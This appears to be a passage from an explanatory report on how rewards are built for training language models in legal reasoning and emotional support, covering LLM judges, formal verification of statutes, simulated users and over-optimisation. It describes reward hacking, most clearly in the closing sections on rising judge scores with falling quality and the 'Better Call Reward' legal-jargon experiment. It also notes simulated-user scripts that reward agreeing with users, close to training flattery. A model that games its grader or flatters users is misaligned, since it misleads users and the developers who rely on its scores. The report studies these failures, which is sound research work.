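The reward gives accuracy much more weight than the judge's score. A right answer with reasoning that the judge rejects earns 1.0, while a wrong answer with reasoning that the judge fully approves earns only 0.3. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel out the judge's small weight. Suppose all four attempts at a question are right and properly formatted, and the judge gives two of them 2 points and the others 0. The rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Only the judge's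 scores affect what the policy learns from this group, and groups like this become more common as the policy improves.

This is concerning because the judge was also Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model the policy started from. The judge probably had no more legal knowledge than the policy, and it assessed the accuracy of article numbers that a program could have looked up.

Cai and colleagues tested the result on two public benchmarks of Chinese law and on 800 exam questions that they had set aside:

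| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.6% |
| The same model after imitation only | 48.0% |
| The same model after RL only | 50.4% |
| The same model after both (Unilaw-R1) | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without this training | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, without this training | 57.6% |

The training improved performance slightly more than doubling the model's size did. In a separate comparison on the exam questions, accuracy rose faster and further with the legal-validity reward than without it. However, that comparison measured only whether the policy chose the right options. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse the policy's step-by-step reasoning, so the judge may have improved its exam results without making its arguments sounder.

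### Rewarding reasoning that raises confidence

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Legal∆*, tried to reward useful reasoning without a judge. Their idea is that good reasoning should make the right answer seem more likely to the model. They calculate the model's raw score for its answer (the *logits*, from which a language model derives its probabilities) with and without the reasoning:

ΔQ = score of the answer given the question and the reasoning − score of the answer given the question alone

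reward = format reward + correctness × σ(0.2 × ΔQ)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If a correct answer is worth 1 point and the reasoning raises its score by 5, the policy earns σ(1), or 0.73, for that part of the reward. It earns 0.50 if the reasoning makes no difference and 0.27 if the reasoning lowers the score by 5. For a completely wrong answer it earns zero, however confident the model is, because the formula multiplies by correctness.

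Dai and colleagues first had the model imitate 450 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then trained it with GRPO on 6,981 examples from JEC-QA and CAIL2018, a collection of Chinese criminal judgments. The tasks were to predict the relevant statutes, the charge and the sentence, to compare cases, and to calculate sums of money. The table shows average scores on these tasks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
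|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 64.2 |
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 62.6 | 67.4 |
| Learning from preferred and rejected answers | 63.7 | 68.4 |
| Legal∆ | 71.4 | 72.2 |

On tests outside the training tasks, Legal∆ improved both models by only 1.9 points. To isolate the effect of ΔQ, Dai and colleagues trained the larger model with a reward for correctness and format alone. On a slightly different average, this version scored 70.5 and the full method 73.5. Nearly three quarters of that difference came from predicting criminal sentences, where ΔQ raised accuracy from 56.2% to 67.1%. ΔQ made the model slightly worse on sums of money, the task with the most definite answers.

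Confidence is a doubtful measure of legal reasoning. A policy could raise ΔQ by writing "the charge is clearly theft" before it answers "theft", or by citing a repealed statute that points to the right charge. The raw scores of all possible answers can also rise together, which increases ΔQ without making any answer more probable. Dai and colleagues found that a larger model assigned higher probability to the correct answers when given reasoning from the full method. This shows that the reasoning leads another model toward the answer, but invalid reasoning can do that too.

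### Turning statutes into programs

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes checking the law itself instead of an answer key. A language model would translate a statute into a formal language, and a small, separate program called a *kernel* would check the translation. Mathematicians already work this way with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For law, the paper proposes extending *Catala* (2021), a programming language designed to follow a statute paragraph by paragraph. Catala represents a rule as a default with exceptions. It reports a conflict if two exceptions apply at once and a gap if nothing applies.

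One of their examples is the calculation of deadlines under the German Civil Code. Suppose an offer reaches a buyer on Friday 30 January 2026, and the buyer has one month to accept it:

1. Under § 187, the day of the event does not count, so the period starts on 31 January. (An exception counts the first day when a period runs from the beginning of a day.)
2. Under § 188(2), the period ends on the day of the next month with the same number as the day of the event, which would be 30 February.
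3. Under § 188(3), if that day does not exist, the period ends on the last day of the month, 28 February.
4. Under § 193, a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day. 28 February is a Saturday, so the buyer has until Monday 2 March.

The kernel would check that the program combines only compatible kinds of values, such as dates and periods. It would also try to prove general constraints, for example that a deadline never falls before the event. It would use a *solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to look for a case that breaks the constraint. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the constraint holds for every possible input.

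The reward has three tiers. Three attempts at the deadline rule might earn the following:

| What the policy's program does | Result of the checks | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the four steps | Well formed, passes every test | Full |
| Ends the period a day early | Well formed, fails a test | Partial |
| Adds a month to a sum of money | Not well formed | Zero |

The mistake in the program that ends the period a day early is easy to make. Heydari and Leowald themselves summarise § 188(2) as ending the period on the day corresponding to "the day preceding the trigger", which is correct if the trigger is the first day that counts, but a day early if the trigger is the event. The faulty program would still satisfy both constraints they suggest for this rule, because its deadline falls after the event and never moves backwards at a weekend.

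Only a test with a known answer can catch the mistake. The offer of 30 January would not catch it, because the faulty program would first calculate 29 February, which does not exist in 2026, and then return 2 March, the correct deadline. An offer received on 10 March would reveal the error, since the program would return 9 April instead of 10 April.

Heydari and Leowald also outline a more fine-grained reward, in which tests count for 0.4 of the total and the other checks count for 0.6. A program could therefore earn at least 0.6 while giving every client the wrong date.

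The paper presents its proposal as a theoretical foundation and does not benchmark it. The evidence that it could work comes from other projects. In one project the paper cites, GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, and 88.8% of its code was syntactically valid, but valid syntax is little evidence that the code expressed the law correctly.

The strongest evidence is from *Law And Order*, in which Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models translate US tax forms into more than 10,000 lines of Lean. Their system ran the code on sample tax returns, found the boxes with wrong values and had the model rewrite the code for those boxes. With GPT-6, the finished program calculated all 51 returns in a separate test set correctly. GPT-6 got 66% right when it worked out the returns with web search but without the program. Han and colleagues used these checks only to repair code,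 but the same comparisons could supply a reward for training a model.

They also chose tax forms over statutes because forms state the law in concrete steps for ordinary taxpayers. The tax authority had therefore already done much of the interpretation that a model would otherwise have to learn.

### Valid programs that misread the law

The main objection to the proposal is that a kernel can prove that a conclusion follows from the program, but not that the program represents the statute correctly. The proposal's three general constraints for five-factor tests illustrate this better than the deadline does. One of Heydari and Leowald's examples concerns Congress's power to regulate activity that substantially affects interstate commerce. They would have the kernel enforce the rule that if an activity is not economic, the other factors cannot justify regulating it. But in *United States v.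 Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court expressly stopped short of a categorical rule against counting the combined effects of noneconomic activity, so the kernel would reject an argument that the Court left open.

Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, measured how much the choice of reference matters. Bae wrote a program that decides whether a Korean company legally counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise, and had four language models write their own. Bae then compared the programs' decisions with the status that listed companies disclosed in 10,901 annual reports. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received the relevant provisions, its programs agreed with Bae's 98.9% of the time but with the disclosures only 89.0% of the time, so a developer who used Bae's program as the answer key would have thought the task almost solved.

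Misreading explains only part of that gap. In a sample of 60 cases where Bae's program disagreed with the disclosures, about 59% seemed to involve ownership rules that the program left out or events before the data began. Companies can also misreport their status. But one provision is ambiguous. A 2014 amendment let some companies keep their old status until March 2018 and provided that they would not qualify under a separate three-year grace period. This could mean that they had no grace period while they kept their old status, or that they could never have one.

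In 189 cases, the answer depended on which reading was used. The disclosures followed the stricter reading in 130 of them and the more generous one in 59. Bae found no court or ministry that had settled which reading is correct. A kernel would accept a program for either reading, and if the person who wrote the test suite favoured one, training on those tests would teach the policy that the other was wrong.

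Heydari and Leowald acknowledge this gap and suggest three ways to narrow it. They would draw tests from worked examples in legal commentaries, so that a program fails if its answer differs from the experts'. They would generate more tests automatically with tools such as *CUTECat* (2024), which can produce hundreds of thousands of test cases for Catala programs in under seven hours of computing time. They would also print the code beside the statute so that lawyers can compare them paragraph by paragraph. They add that ordinary language models can also misread a statute, invent sources and miscalculate.

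Commentaries are the most convincing part of this reply, because their authors wrote the examples without knowing what the program would do. One example from 10 March would catch the deadline error. But commentaries mostly cover well-known rules, and a few examples can leave many exceptions untested. The sample returns that Han and colleagues used for repairs covered about 94% of the boxes on the tax forms but only 44% of the alternative paths through the calculations. Automatic tests can reach the remaining paths and reveal conflicts or gaps, but someone still has to supply the correct legal result for each case.

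The reference code can also be wrong. Han and colleagues compared 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with the reference code. They proved 43 equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Six of the differences were the model's errors. In the seventh, the reference code gave widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the instructions specified $200,000, so training on it would have penalised the correct program.

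In mathematics, *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) gives a reward only when the policy's translation is equivalent to a reference translation. Doing the same for law would catch more misreadings than a set of tests, but experts would first have to translate each statute and agree on its meaning.

### Words such as "reasonable"

Some statutes deliberately avoid a precise rule. If a contract for 500 chairs sets no delivery date, the Uniform Commercial Code requires delivery within a "reasonable time". A program can check that an answer discusses the distance, the season and the custom of the trade, but not whether six weeks is reasonable. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this *open texture*, meaning that a rule has clear cases at its core and doubtful ones around the edge. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars but may or may not cover a toy car.

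For such questions, Heydari and Leowald promise only to check the structure of an argument. The kernel would confirm that the argument addresses every required factor in the right order, and a language model would judge each one. This check is useful because lawyers do forget factors, but like a rubric that awards points for coverage, it would pass an argument that gave a foolish reason under every heading.

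They also argue that precedent gradually makes open questions checkable. Suppose a court holds that a moped is a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A later court must then treat an equally fast motor scooter the same way. An ambulance raises a new consideration, so a court could decide that case either way. As courts decide more cases, fewer combinations of reasons remain open.

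This works only while the precedent stands and someone has correctly identified the reasons in both cases. In a footnote, Heydari and Leowald mention a dispute about whether a dredge was legally a "vessel". A federal appeals court held that it was not, treating the question as settled by its earlier decision about a similar construction platform. The Supreme Court reversed the dredge ruling in 2005, so a program that encoded the appeals court's precedent would have approved the losing answer.

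Some standards also change in practice without becoming more precise. Bae examined German decisions about whether hospitals that fell below a minimum number of cases could keep performing certain procedures. The decision depends on whether there are "justified substantial doubts" about a hospital's future case numbers. Over four years, the share of these hospitals that kept their permission rose from 34% to 64%, and no fixed threshold could reproduce the decisions.

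### Court outcomes as answer keys

Courts have decided millions of cases, so their judgments are an obvious source of answers for training. In *legal judgment prediction*, a model predicts the charge, the applicable statutes and the sentence, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment, or only who wins. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025), a project on Indian law, labels each decision 1 if the court accepted the petition and 0 if it did not.

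A judgment settles what the parties must do, unless a higher court changes it, and in common-law countries it may also bind later courts. The losing side may still have argued well. In *Kirksey v. Kirksey*, the case about the widowed sister-in-law, the judge who wrote the court's opinion said he was inclined to enforce the promise, but his colleagues disagreed. A grader that used the outcome of that case as its answer key would mark his view as wrong.

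A policy can also predict courts well for the wrong reasons, for example by always predicting dismissal where most appeals fail. The description of the facts can reveal the result, because judges usually write it after deciding and include what supports their decision. *A Short Survey of Viewing Large Language Models in Legal Aspect* (2023) warns that labels taken automatically from old judgments can reflect the style of the documents or the make-up of the dataset, so high scores alone do not establish legal reasoning that transfers to other cases.

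Using outcomes to select reasoning has the same weakness. Hu and colleagues built 2.73 million training examples from Chinese court documents, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They kept a piece of reasoning only if the model they were training could reach the court's answer after reading it. This filter can still keep bad arguments for the court's answer. The Korean trees of legal issues partly avoid this problem by using the court's conclusion on each issue as well as its final order.

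There is a serious case for grading models on how well they predict court decisions. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that by "law" he meant nothing more than prophecies of what courts will do. A client deciding whether to settle mainly wants to know the chance of winning, so the court's decision is the right label for that task. It is less suitable for training a model to write briefs, because a brief is supposed to influence the decision. A forecast of what a judge will decide also doesn't help the judge work out which side has the better argument.

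## Can a simulated person supply the reward for emotional support?

A legal grader can use millions of court decisions, however imperfectly. Emotional support leaves no such record, and a grieving friend can hear only one first reply. A *simulated user* is a language model that plays a person in conversation and may also report how that person feels. A developer can restart it at the same moment each time to test as many replies as training requires.

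A simulated user also addresses the lack of an answer key. Developers can't look up what "a good long life" means to a stranger, so they decide what it means to a fictional character instead. The reward is then only as good as the character's resemblance to real people.

### How a conversation becomes a score

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company Tencent used simulated users to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Many of the same researchers had built the simulator, SAGE, to test models, and *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

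Each character has a persona (age, job, hobbies, way of speaking), a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. A language model writes these from random ingredients, such as a few personality traits and a topic like breaking up with a partner. There are eight hidden intentions, including wanting someone to listen, wanting advice that works and wanting sincere praise. The language model also writes rules in advance for which kinds of reply will raise or lower the character's mood. A conversation then runs as follows:

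1. The simulated user describes the problem, and the policy replies without seeing the hidden intention.
2. The simulator works through a series of questions about how the reply would affect this character. It writes down the character's "inner thoughts" and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100.
3. The simulator writes the character's next message to suit the new mood, so a disappointed character may turn curt or irritable.
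4. The conversation ends when the character is satisfied, the score falls to zero or the turns run out.

reward = final emotion score ÷ 100

Suppose the grieving friend is such a character, wants to be listened to, and starts with a score of 40. The policy first replies that a long life is a blessing, and the score drops to 25. It then responds to the friend's irritation by asking about the mother, and the conversation ends with a score of 70. The reward is 0.70 for the whole conversation, including the clumsy opening.

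Wang and colleagues trained on 500 scenarios and tested on 100 others. They compared GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model to predict the reward and reinforces replies that do better than predicted. In half of the runs, they prompted the policy to write out its thoughts before each reply. A conversation counts as failed if the emotion score ends below 10.

| Model | Emotional support | Failed | Casual chat | Failed |
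|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 | 58% |
| PPO, no thinking | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 | 37% |
| PPO, with thinking | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 | 30% |
| GRPO, no thinking | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 | 40% |
| GRPO, with thinking | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 | 42% |

The best of these models came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4 on emotional support and was then one of the strongest models available. Training hardly changed the best model's scores in mathematics and programming. It gained 66 points in emotional support but only 24 in casual chat, which it had not been trained on. It beat OpenAI's o3 by 16.5 points on emotional support but trailed it by 21 points in chat.

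Thinking before replying raised the score under both algorithms. Without it, the models tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you", which suit almost any sad message. Under PPO, an AI judge rated the thinking model higher on insight and empathy but lower on practical suggestions.

Wang and colleagues then made the simulated users harder to please. These users revealed less about what they wanted and responded well only to replies that met their hidden intention. When both kinds of user received the same sample replies, 52.4% of the replies improved the ordinary users' moods and 33.1% improved the harder users' moods. Training with the harder users produced a worse policy, even for dealing with harder users. In tests with them, it scored 44.7, while the policy trained with ordinary users scored 59.6. The researchers suggest that reserved users gave a weak policy too little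 feedback to learn from. This is a problem for making simulated users realistic, because many people in distress are reserved.

### What "verifiable" means here

The emotion scores in RLVER come from DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model that estimates how a fictional character would feel. The name RLVER includes the words "verifiable emotion rewards", and Wang and colleagues call the scores deterministic, but no fixed check produces them. Even if the simulator always gave the same conversation the same score, that score could be wrong. Researchers can read the character's inner thoughts to see the reason given for each change in mood, which they can't do with a learned reward model, but that reason can still be wrong.

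The simulator does provide a limited check. It has access to the character's hidden intention and reaction rules, so it can compare each reply with a script that the policy can't access. This task is more definite than judging empathy in general. However, a language model also wrote the scripts, and some of them teach questionable lessons. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the character wants the other person to agree that they did nothing wrong, so the policy gets a higher reward for agreeing, which comes close to training it to flatter.

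Wang and colleagues cite evidence from SAGE that the emotion score tracks established psychological measures. The main one is the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about qualities such as empathy and sincerity in a relationship, particularly in counselling. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the emotion score and ratings on twelve statements from this questionnaire, but no client gave those ratings. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the user, wrote the inner thoughts and set the emotion score. It then rated those thoughts against the twelve statements. A model's score should match its rating of the thoughts it wrote to explain that score, whether or not a real person would have reacted the same way. A second correlation, of 0.79 with the quality of the dialogue, has a similar weakness, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria and DeepSeek-V3 applied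 them.

In a more independent test, Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with three other simulators. All four ranked ten models similarly, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.94. But the average score rose from 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 to 64.8 with GPT-4o, which gave more credit for surface reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!" If a simulator raises every reply's score by the same amount, GRPO cancels out the increase. It doesn't cancel out extra credit for one kind of reply, so a policy could learn to produce that kind.

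In the other test, four annotators read 100 excerpts, with the same information as the simulator, and said whether the character's mood should rise or fall. The simulator agreed with an individual annotator 85.3% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. The simulator therefore seems to follow the script about as well as another reader would. However, the annotators judged only the direction of the change, and they were also imagining the character. Someone who really wanted to be listened to might react differently from what the annotators and the simulator predicted.

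The AttuneBench results are less encouraging, since all eleven models that Lubrano and colleagues tested were poor at naming real participants' feelings. A simulator never has this problem with an invented character, because whatever feelings it assigns to the character are correct by definition.

### The same simulator in training and testing

By default, DeepSeek-V3 simulated the person reacting to the policy's replies in both RLVER's training and its test, though the test scenarios were new. The policy's score would therefore have risen whether it had learned to comfort people or had learned DeepSeek-V3's particular preferences.

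A later paper, *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026), helps to separate the two by rerunning the SAGE test with three newer or different judges. A conversation counts as a success if it reaches the top emotion score.

| Judge | Untrained model | RLVER | RLVER's successes | RLVER's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (original) | 13.3 | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
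| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 24% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 0% | 1% |

Every judge found a large improvement, so the policy had learned more than one model's quirks. But the gain shrank from 66 points to between 33 and 46. Huang and colleagues may have tested one of the weaker RLVER models, which would explain part of the difference, though even the weakest of the four had gained 48 points with the original simulator. The last two columns also show that the absolute numbers mean little, since RLVER almost never failed but also never fully succeeded when GPT-5.5 was the judge.

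RLVER's training helped much less on tests with other designs. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the released RLVER model on EQ-Bench 3, the role-play benchmark with an AI judge, where it scored 61.8, compared with 60.1 before training. Huang and colleagues found changes from −0.1 to +1.7 points on the same benchmark, depending on the judge. On EMPA, another test with simulated users, RLVER beat the untrained model by 10.7 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro but scored below it under the other two judges. Most of what RLVER learned seems to help little outside conversations like SAGE's.

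### Rewarding improvement instead of the final mood

A single score for a whole conversation doesn't show which replies helped. The friend's final score of 70 rewards the clumsy opening along with the good question. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to credit each reply separately in *MICA*, a project led from the company NatureSelect.

They adapted EMPA for training. EMPA divides the simulation into three roles, which a single model can fill: the *actor* plays the user, the *judge* scores the replies, and the *director* regulates how the user's psychological state develops. The judge tracks three needs: *cognitive* (having one's situation understood), *affective* (having one's feelings recognised) and *proactive* (regaining the ability to act). The numbers for these needs, *x*, *y* and *z*, place the user at some distance from a fully supported state:

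distance = √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²)

Suppose one user starts with a cognitive need of 6, an affective need of 8 and no proactive need, at a distance of √(36 + 64), or 10. A reply that fully meets the cognitive need brings the distance down to 8. Another user is nearly settled at a distance of 2, and a tactless reply pushes them out to 3. A reward based on the current distance would favour the tactless reply, because 3 is closer to the goal than 8. MICA rewards the change:

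reward for a reply = distance before it − distance after it

| | Distance before | Distance after | Reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful reply to a distressed user | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Tactless reply to a nearly settled user | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The improvements in a conversation add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so their total ranks conversations that start with the same user in the same order as the final distance alone. The new reward makes a difference only if training credits each reply separately.

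GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, but two conversations no longer share a prompt once the first replies differ. MICA therefore makes two rougher comparisons and averages them. The first compares each reply's immediate improvement with that of every other reply in four conversations that began the same way. The second adds up the improvements from that reply to the end of the conversation, discounting each later turn by a further 5%, and compares the total with those of the other conversations at the same turn. Suppose "What was she like?" changes nothing at first, but the policy's response to the memory the friend then shares brings an improvement of 4. The question's immediate improvement is 0, but its total includes 0.95 × 4, or 3.8, from the later response.

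In the main experiments, an open model, Qwen3-235B, played the user and judged the replies during training. The EMPA test used Gemini 2.5 Pro for both roles:

| Policy | Untrained | GRPO, one total per conversation | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |

Both methods used the same improvements, so the difference between them comes from how they divided the credit. Zhang and colleagues also compared two rewards on Qwen3-8B, one based on the current distance and one based on improvement. When training compared replies from all turns, early and late, with each other, rewarding distance produced a score of 18.2 and rewarding improvement produced 38.5. When training compared only replies at the same turn, the scores were 31.5 and 34.0, so the choice of reward mattered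 less.

Changing the judge used in training moved the EMPA scores by less than 3 points, so EMPA is better protected against one model's preferences than RLVER was. This does not protect against a mistake in EMPA's account of what people need, because training and testing both use that account. The 7B model improved by only 1.3 points on a version of EQ-Bench, which does not use EMPA's account.

### Adding the supporter's point of view

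A simulated user's mood doesn't show whether the policy understood the person or happened to use a pleasing phrase. PERM also evaluates the supporter's side of the conversation, drawing on the *empathy cycle*, a psychological theory in which one person takes in another's experience and expresses an understanding of it, and the other person then feels understood.

The policy first writes a private analysis of the person's feelings and then a reply. GPT-4o mini, as the AI judge, gives three scores between 0 and 1. *Resonation* is how well the analysis identifies the feelings, their causes and any unspoken needs. *Expression* is how well the reply conveys that understanding. *Reception* is the seeker's view: the judge imagines how the person would receive the reply. PERM combines them with a harmonic mean:

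empathy score = 3 ÷ (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

Under the harmonic mean, a policy that scores 0.75 on all three measures gets 0.75. One that scores 1, 1 and 0.25 has the same ordinary average but gets 3 ÷ (1 + 1 + 4), or 0.5. Perceptive analysis and warm wording therefore cannot fully make up for a reply that leaves the person unmoved. A fourth score, from a bystander's view, lowers the reward for rambling, repetition and flattery.

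Wang and colleagues trained the same 7B model as RLVER on 3,000 single replies. Its EQ-Bench 3 score rose from 60.1 to 66.6, while a general-purpose reward model brought it to 62.3. They then removed one part of the reward at a time:

| Part removed | EQ-Bench 3 score |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6 |
| Resonation | 62.3 |
| Expression | 66.2 |
| Reception | 65.6 |
| Bystander | 64.9 |

The simulated listener contributed about one point, compared with more than four from the grade for the private analysis. Removing the bystander made the replies seem warmer but less useful in practice, so the penalty was working as intended.

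PERM's skills didn't carry over to longer conversations. In Huang and colleagues' tests with SAGE, PERM scored 0.4 and 1.7 points above the untrained model under two judges and 4.6 points below it under GPT-5.5. The RLVER and PERM papers both describe their result as greater empathy, but RLVER improved a great deal with SAGE's simulated users and hardly at all on EQ-Bench 3, while PERM improved on EQ-Bench 3 but not with the simulated users.

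### Criteria that change during the conversation

Someone may need reassurance at first, then help making sense of what happened, and finally a plan. Huang and colleagues propose CARE, a method that changes the grading criteria as these needs change. Before each reply, a separate model reads the conversation so far and writes a new rubric under the same three headings as EMPA, with weights that add up to 1. An AI judge scores the policy's candidate replies against that rubric, and GRPO compares them.

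For a parent who blamed themselves for a son's withdrawal, the rubric gave the affective heading the largest weight, 0.45. For someone with a leaking pipe and a brother who wouldn't help, it gave 0.45 to the proactive heading, 0.30 to the cognitive and 0.25 to the affective. One reply about the pipe averaged 3.5 out of 5 on the proactive and cognitive criteria and 2.5 on the affective ones, for a weighted total of 3.25. With the parent's weights, the same scores would have totaled 3.05.

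CARE is the only one of these rewards trained on human choices between replies. Huang and colleagues took contexts from support conversations with real users, had several strong models reply, and asked annotators which of two replies was better. They trained the rubric writer on 2,800 of these pairs, rewarding it when its rubric scored the chosen reply higher. On 166 new pairs, its rubrics scored the human choice higher 59.4% of the time and the other reply higher 29.1% of the time, and tied on the rest. That is well above chance, but a policy in training would still receive the wrong signal on the pairs where the other reply scored higher.

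Training on the human choices changed what the rubrics emphasised. Before this training, the cognitive heading had the largest weight at nearly every stage. Afterwards, the affective heading had the largest weight early in the conversation, and the cognitive heading overtook it at around the eighth turn.

Huang and colleagues put CARE's reward into both RLVER and MICA. The table shows the RLVER version beside the two original methods, all with the same 7B model:

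| Test and judge | RLVER | MICA | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.5 | 79.0 | 91.4 |
| SAGE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.1 | 83.5 | 98.9 |
| SAGE, GPT-5.5 | 65.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 |
| EMPA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.1 | 52.1 | 95.8 |
| EMPA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.7 | 28.1 | 83.5 |
| EMPA, GPT-5.5 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

CARE leads under every judge, but its lead over MICA on EMPA is 13 points with GPT-5.5 and 55 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The larger leads may be inflated for two reasons. First, a DeepSeek judge is not fully independent, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the first rubrics that the rubric writer learned from, and a smaller DeepSeek model graded the replies in training. Second, the MICA model is Huang and colleagues' own reproduction, which scored 28.1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas the original MICA paper reported 58.2 for the same base model and judge.

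Fixing the criteria lowered the SAGE score more than fixing the weights did. When the researchers fixed the weights at one third each, the score under DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 91.4 to 64.2. When they let the weights change but used six fixed criteria, it fell to 41.6.

The 98.9 is somewhat suspect because it means a small model satisfied almost every simulated user and failed none. The same model scored 59.6 out of 100 on EQ-Bench 3 with the same Gemini judge. GPT-5.5 rated it less warm on that benchmark than the untrained model, at 7.8 out of 20 compared with 9.7. SAGE's simulated users may have become too easy to please for their scores to distinguish a good supporter from an excellent one.

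### What real people have judged

RLVER and MICA use AI judges to measure the gains they report. PERM and CARE each include a blind comparison by people.

Wang and colleagues recruited 68 participants online to evaluate PERM. In everyday situations, PERM's replies won 62.5% of comparisons against the untrained model, for both empathy and overall emotional intelligence. Against the general-purpose reward model, its win rate ranged from 50.0% for empathy in everyday situations to 72.2% for overall emotional intelligence on EQ-Bench scenarios. Each figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and the 70% preference in the paper's headline reflects the upper end of these results.

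In CARE's human evaluation, 15 annotators with backgrounds in psychology read conversations and chose the best of three final replies. Excluding ties, they chose CARE 51.5% of the time, RLVER 24.6% and MICA 23.9%. This is evidence for CARE, although the conversations came from the same collection as its human training data. The near-tie between RLVER and MICA gives more reason to doubt simulated users, because MICA had beaten RLVER by 17 to 32 points with SAGE's characters under all three judges. Perhaps MICA's advantage appears only over a whole conversation, and these annotators compared only final replies. Or the simulated users may have rewarded something that people don't notice or don't want. The study did not include the model RLVER was trained from, so it cannot show whether people would prefer RLVER to that model.

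Including SAGE's four annotators, 87 people across the five papers judged replies meant for somebody else. Nobody in these studies brought their own problem to a trained model and then said whether it had helped. The count doesn't cover all research on simulated users, but it is weak evidence that a simulated user's mood can stand in for a person's.

A developer could start by testing a simulator on existing conversations. In AttuneBench, eleven participants ranked three replies at each turn and recorded how they felt. The simulator could use these notes to play each participant and rank the same replies. If its rankings did not match the participant's, there would be little reason to use it to generate millions of rewards.

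## What happens when a model learns to satisfy the grader instead of the task?

A developer can compare a grader's scores with human judgments before training starts, but only on the kinds of responses that exist at the time. If the grader overrates a feature such as length or reassurance, training leads the policy to produce more and more of it, until the grader is scoring text unlike anything in the original comparison.

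The result is *over-optimisation*, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to track levels off or falls. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that as training against a reward model moved the policy further from its starting point, true quality rose, peaked and then declined, while the reward kept rising. The problem is hard to notice because the policy does improve at first.

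*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) found the same curve with rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model not used for rewards, both graded the trained model's answers to a separate set of hard questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%.

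The unseen judge has biases too. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down but could not make it change direction. A bias that grew as the policy's style changed could, but the answers had also become more uniform and template-like, which supports the unseen judge's scores.

Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, using the same selection for all attempts at a prompt. No single trick then earns a reward every time. These are the unseen judge's scores:

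| Training | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, stopping an ordinary run near its peak would have produced a better model than continuing to train with dropped criteria. The unseen judge costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, which is too expensive for grading every attempt but affordable for deciding when to stop. The developer would need to choose the stopping point using questions that aren't in the final test.

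### Rewarding the look of legal work

*Better Call Reward* gives an extreme example from law. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, using a reward that ignored whether the answer was right:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

They measured each feature in standard deviations above or below the untrained model's average, with a cap of 3 in either direction. Then they tested the model on 320 other questions:

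| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Answers in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |

Accuracy fell on all 16 types of task, and to zero on nine. The missing answers explain the whole drop, since 10.9% of 0.657 is 0.072. It is unclear whether the model's legal ability changed, because it gave only about 35 answers after training. Its accuracy when it does answer could plausibly be from 49% to 79%, and on a smaller test it got one of five right.

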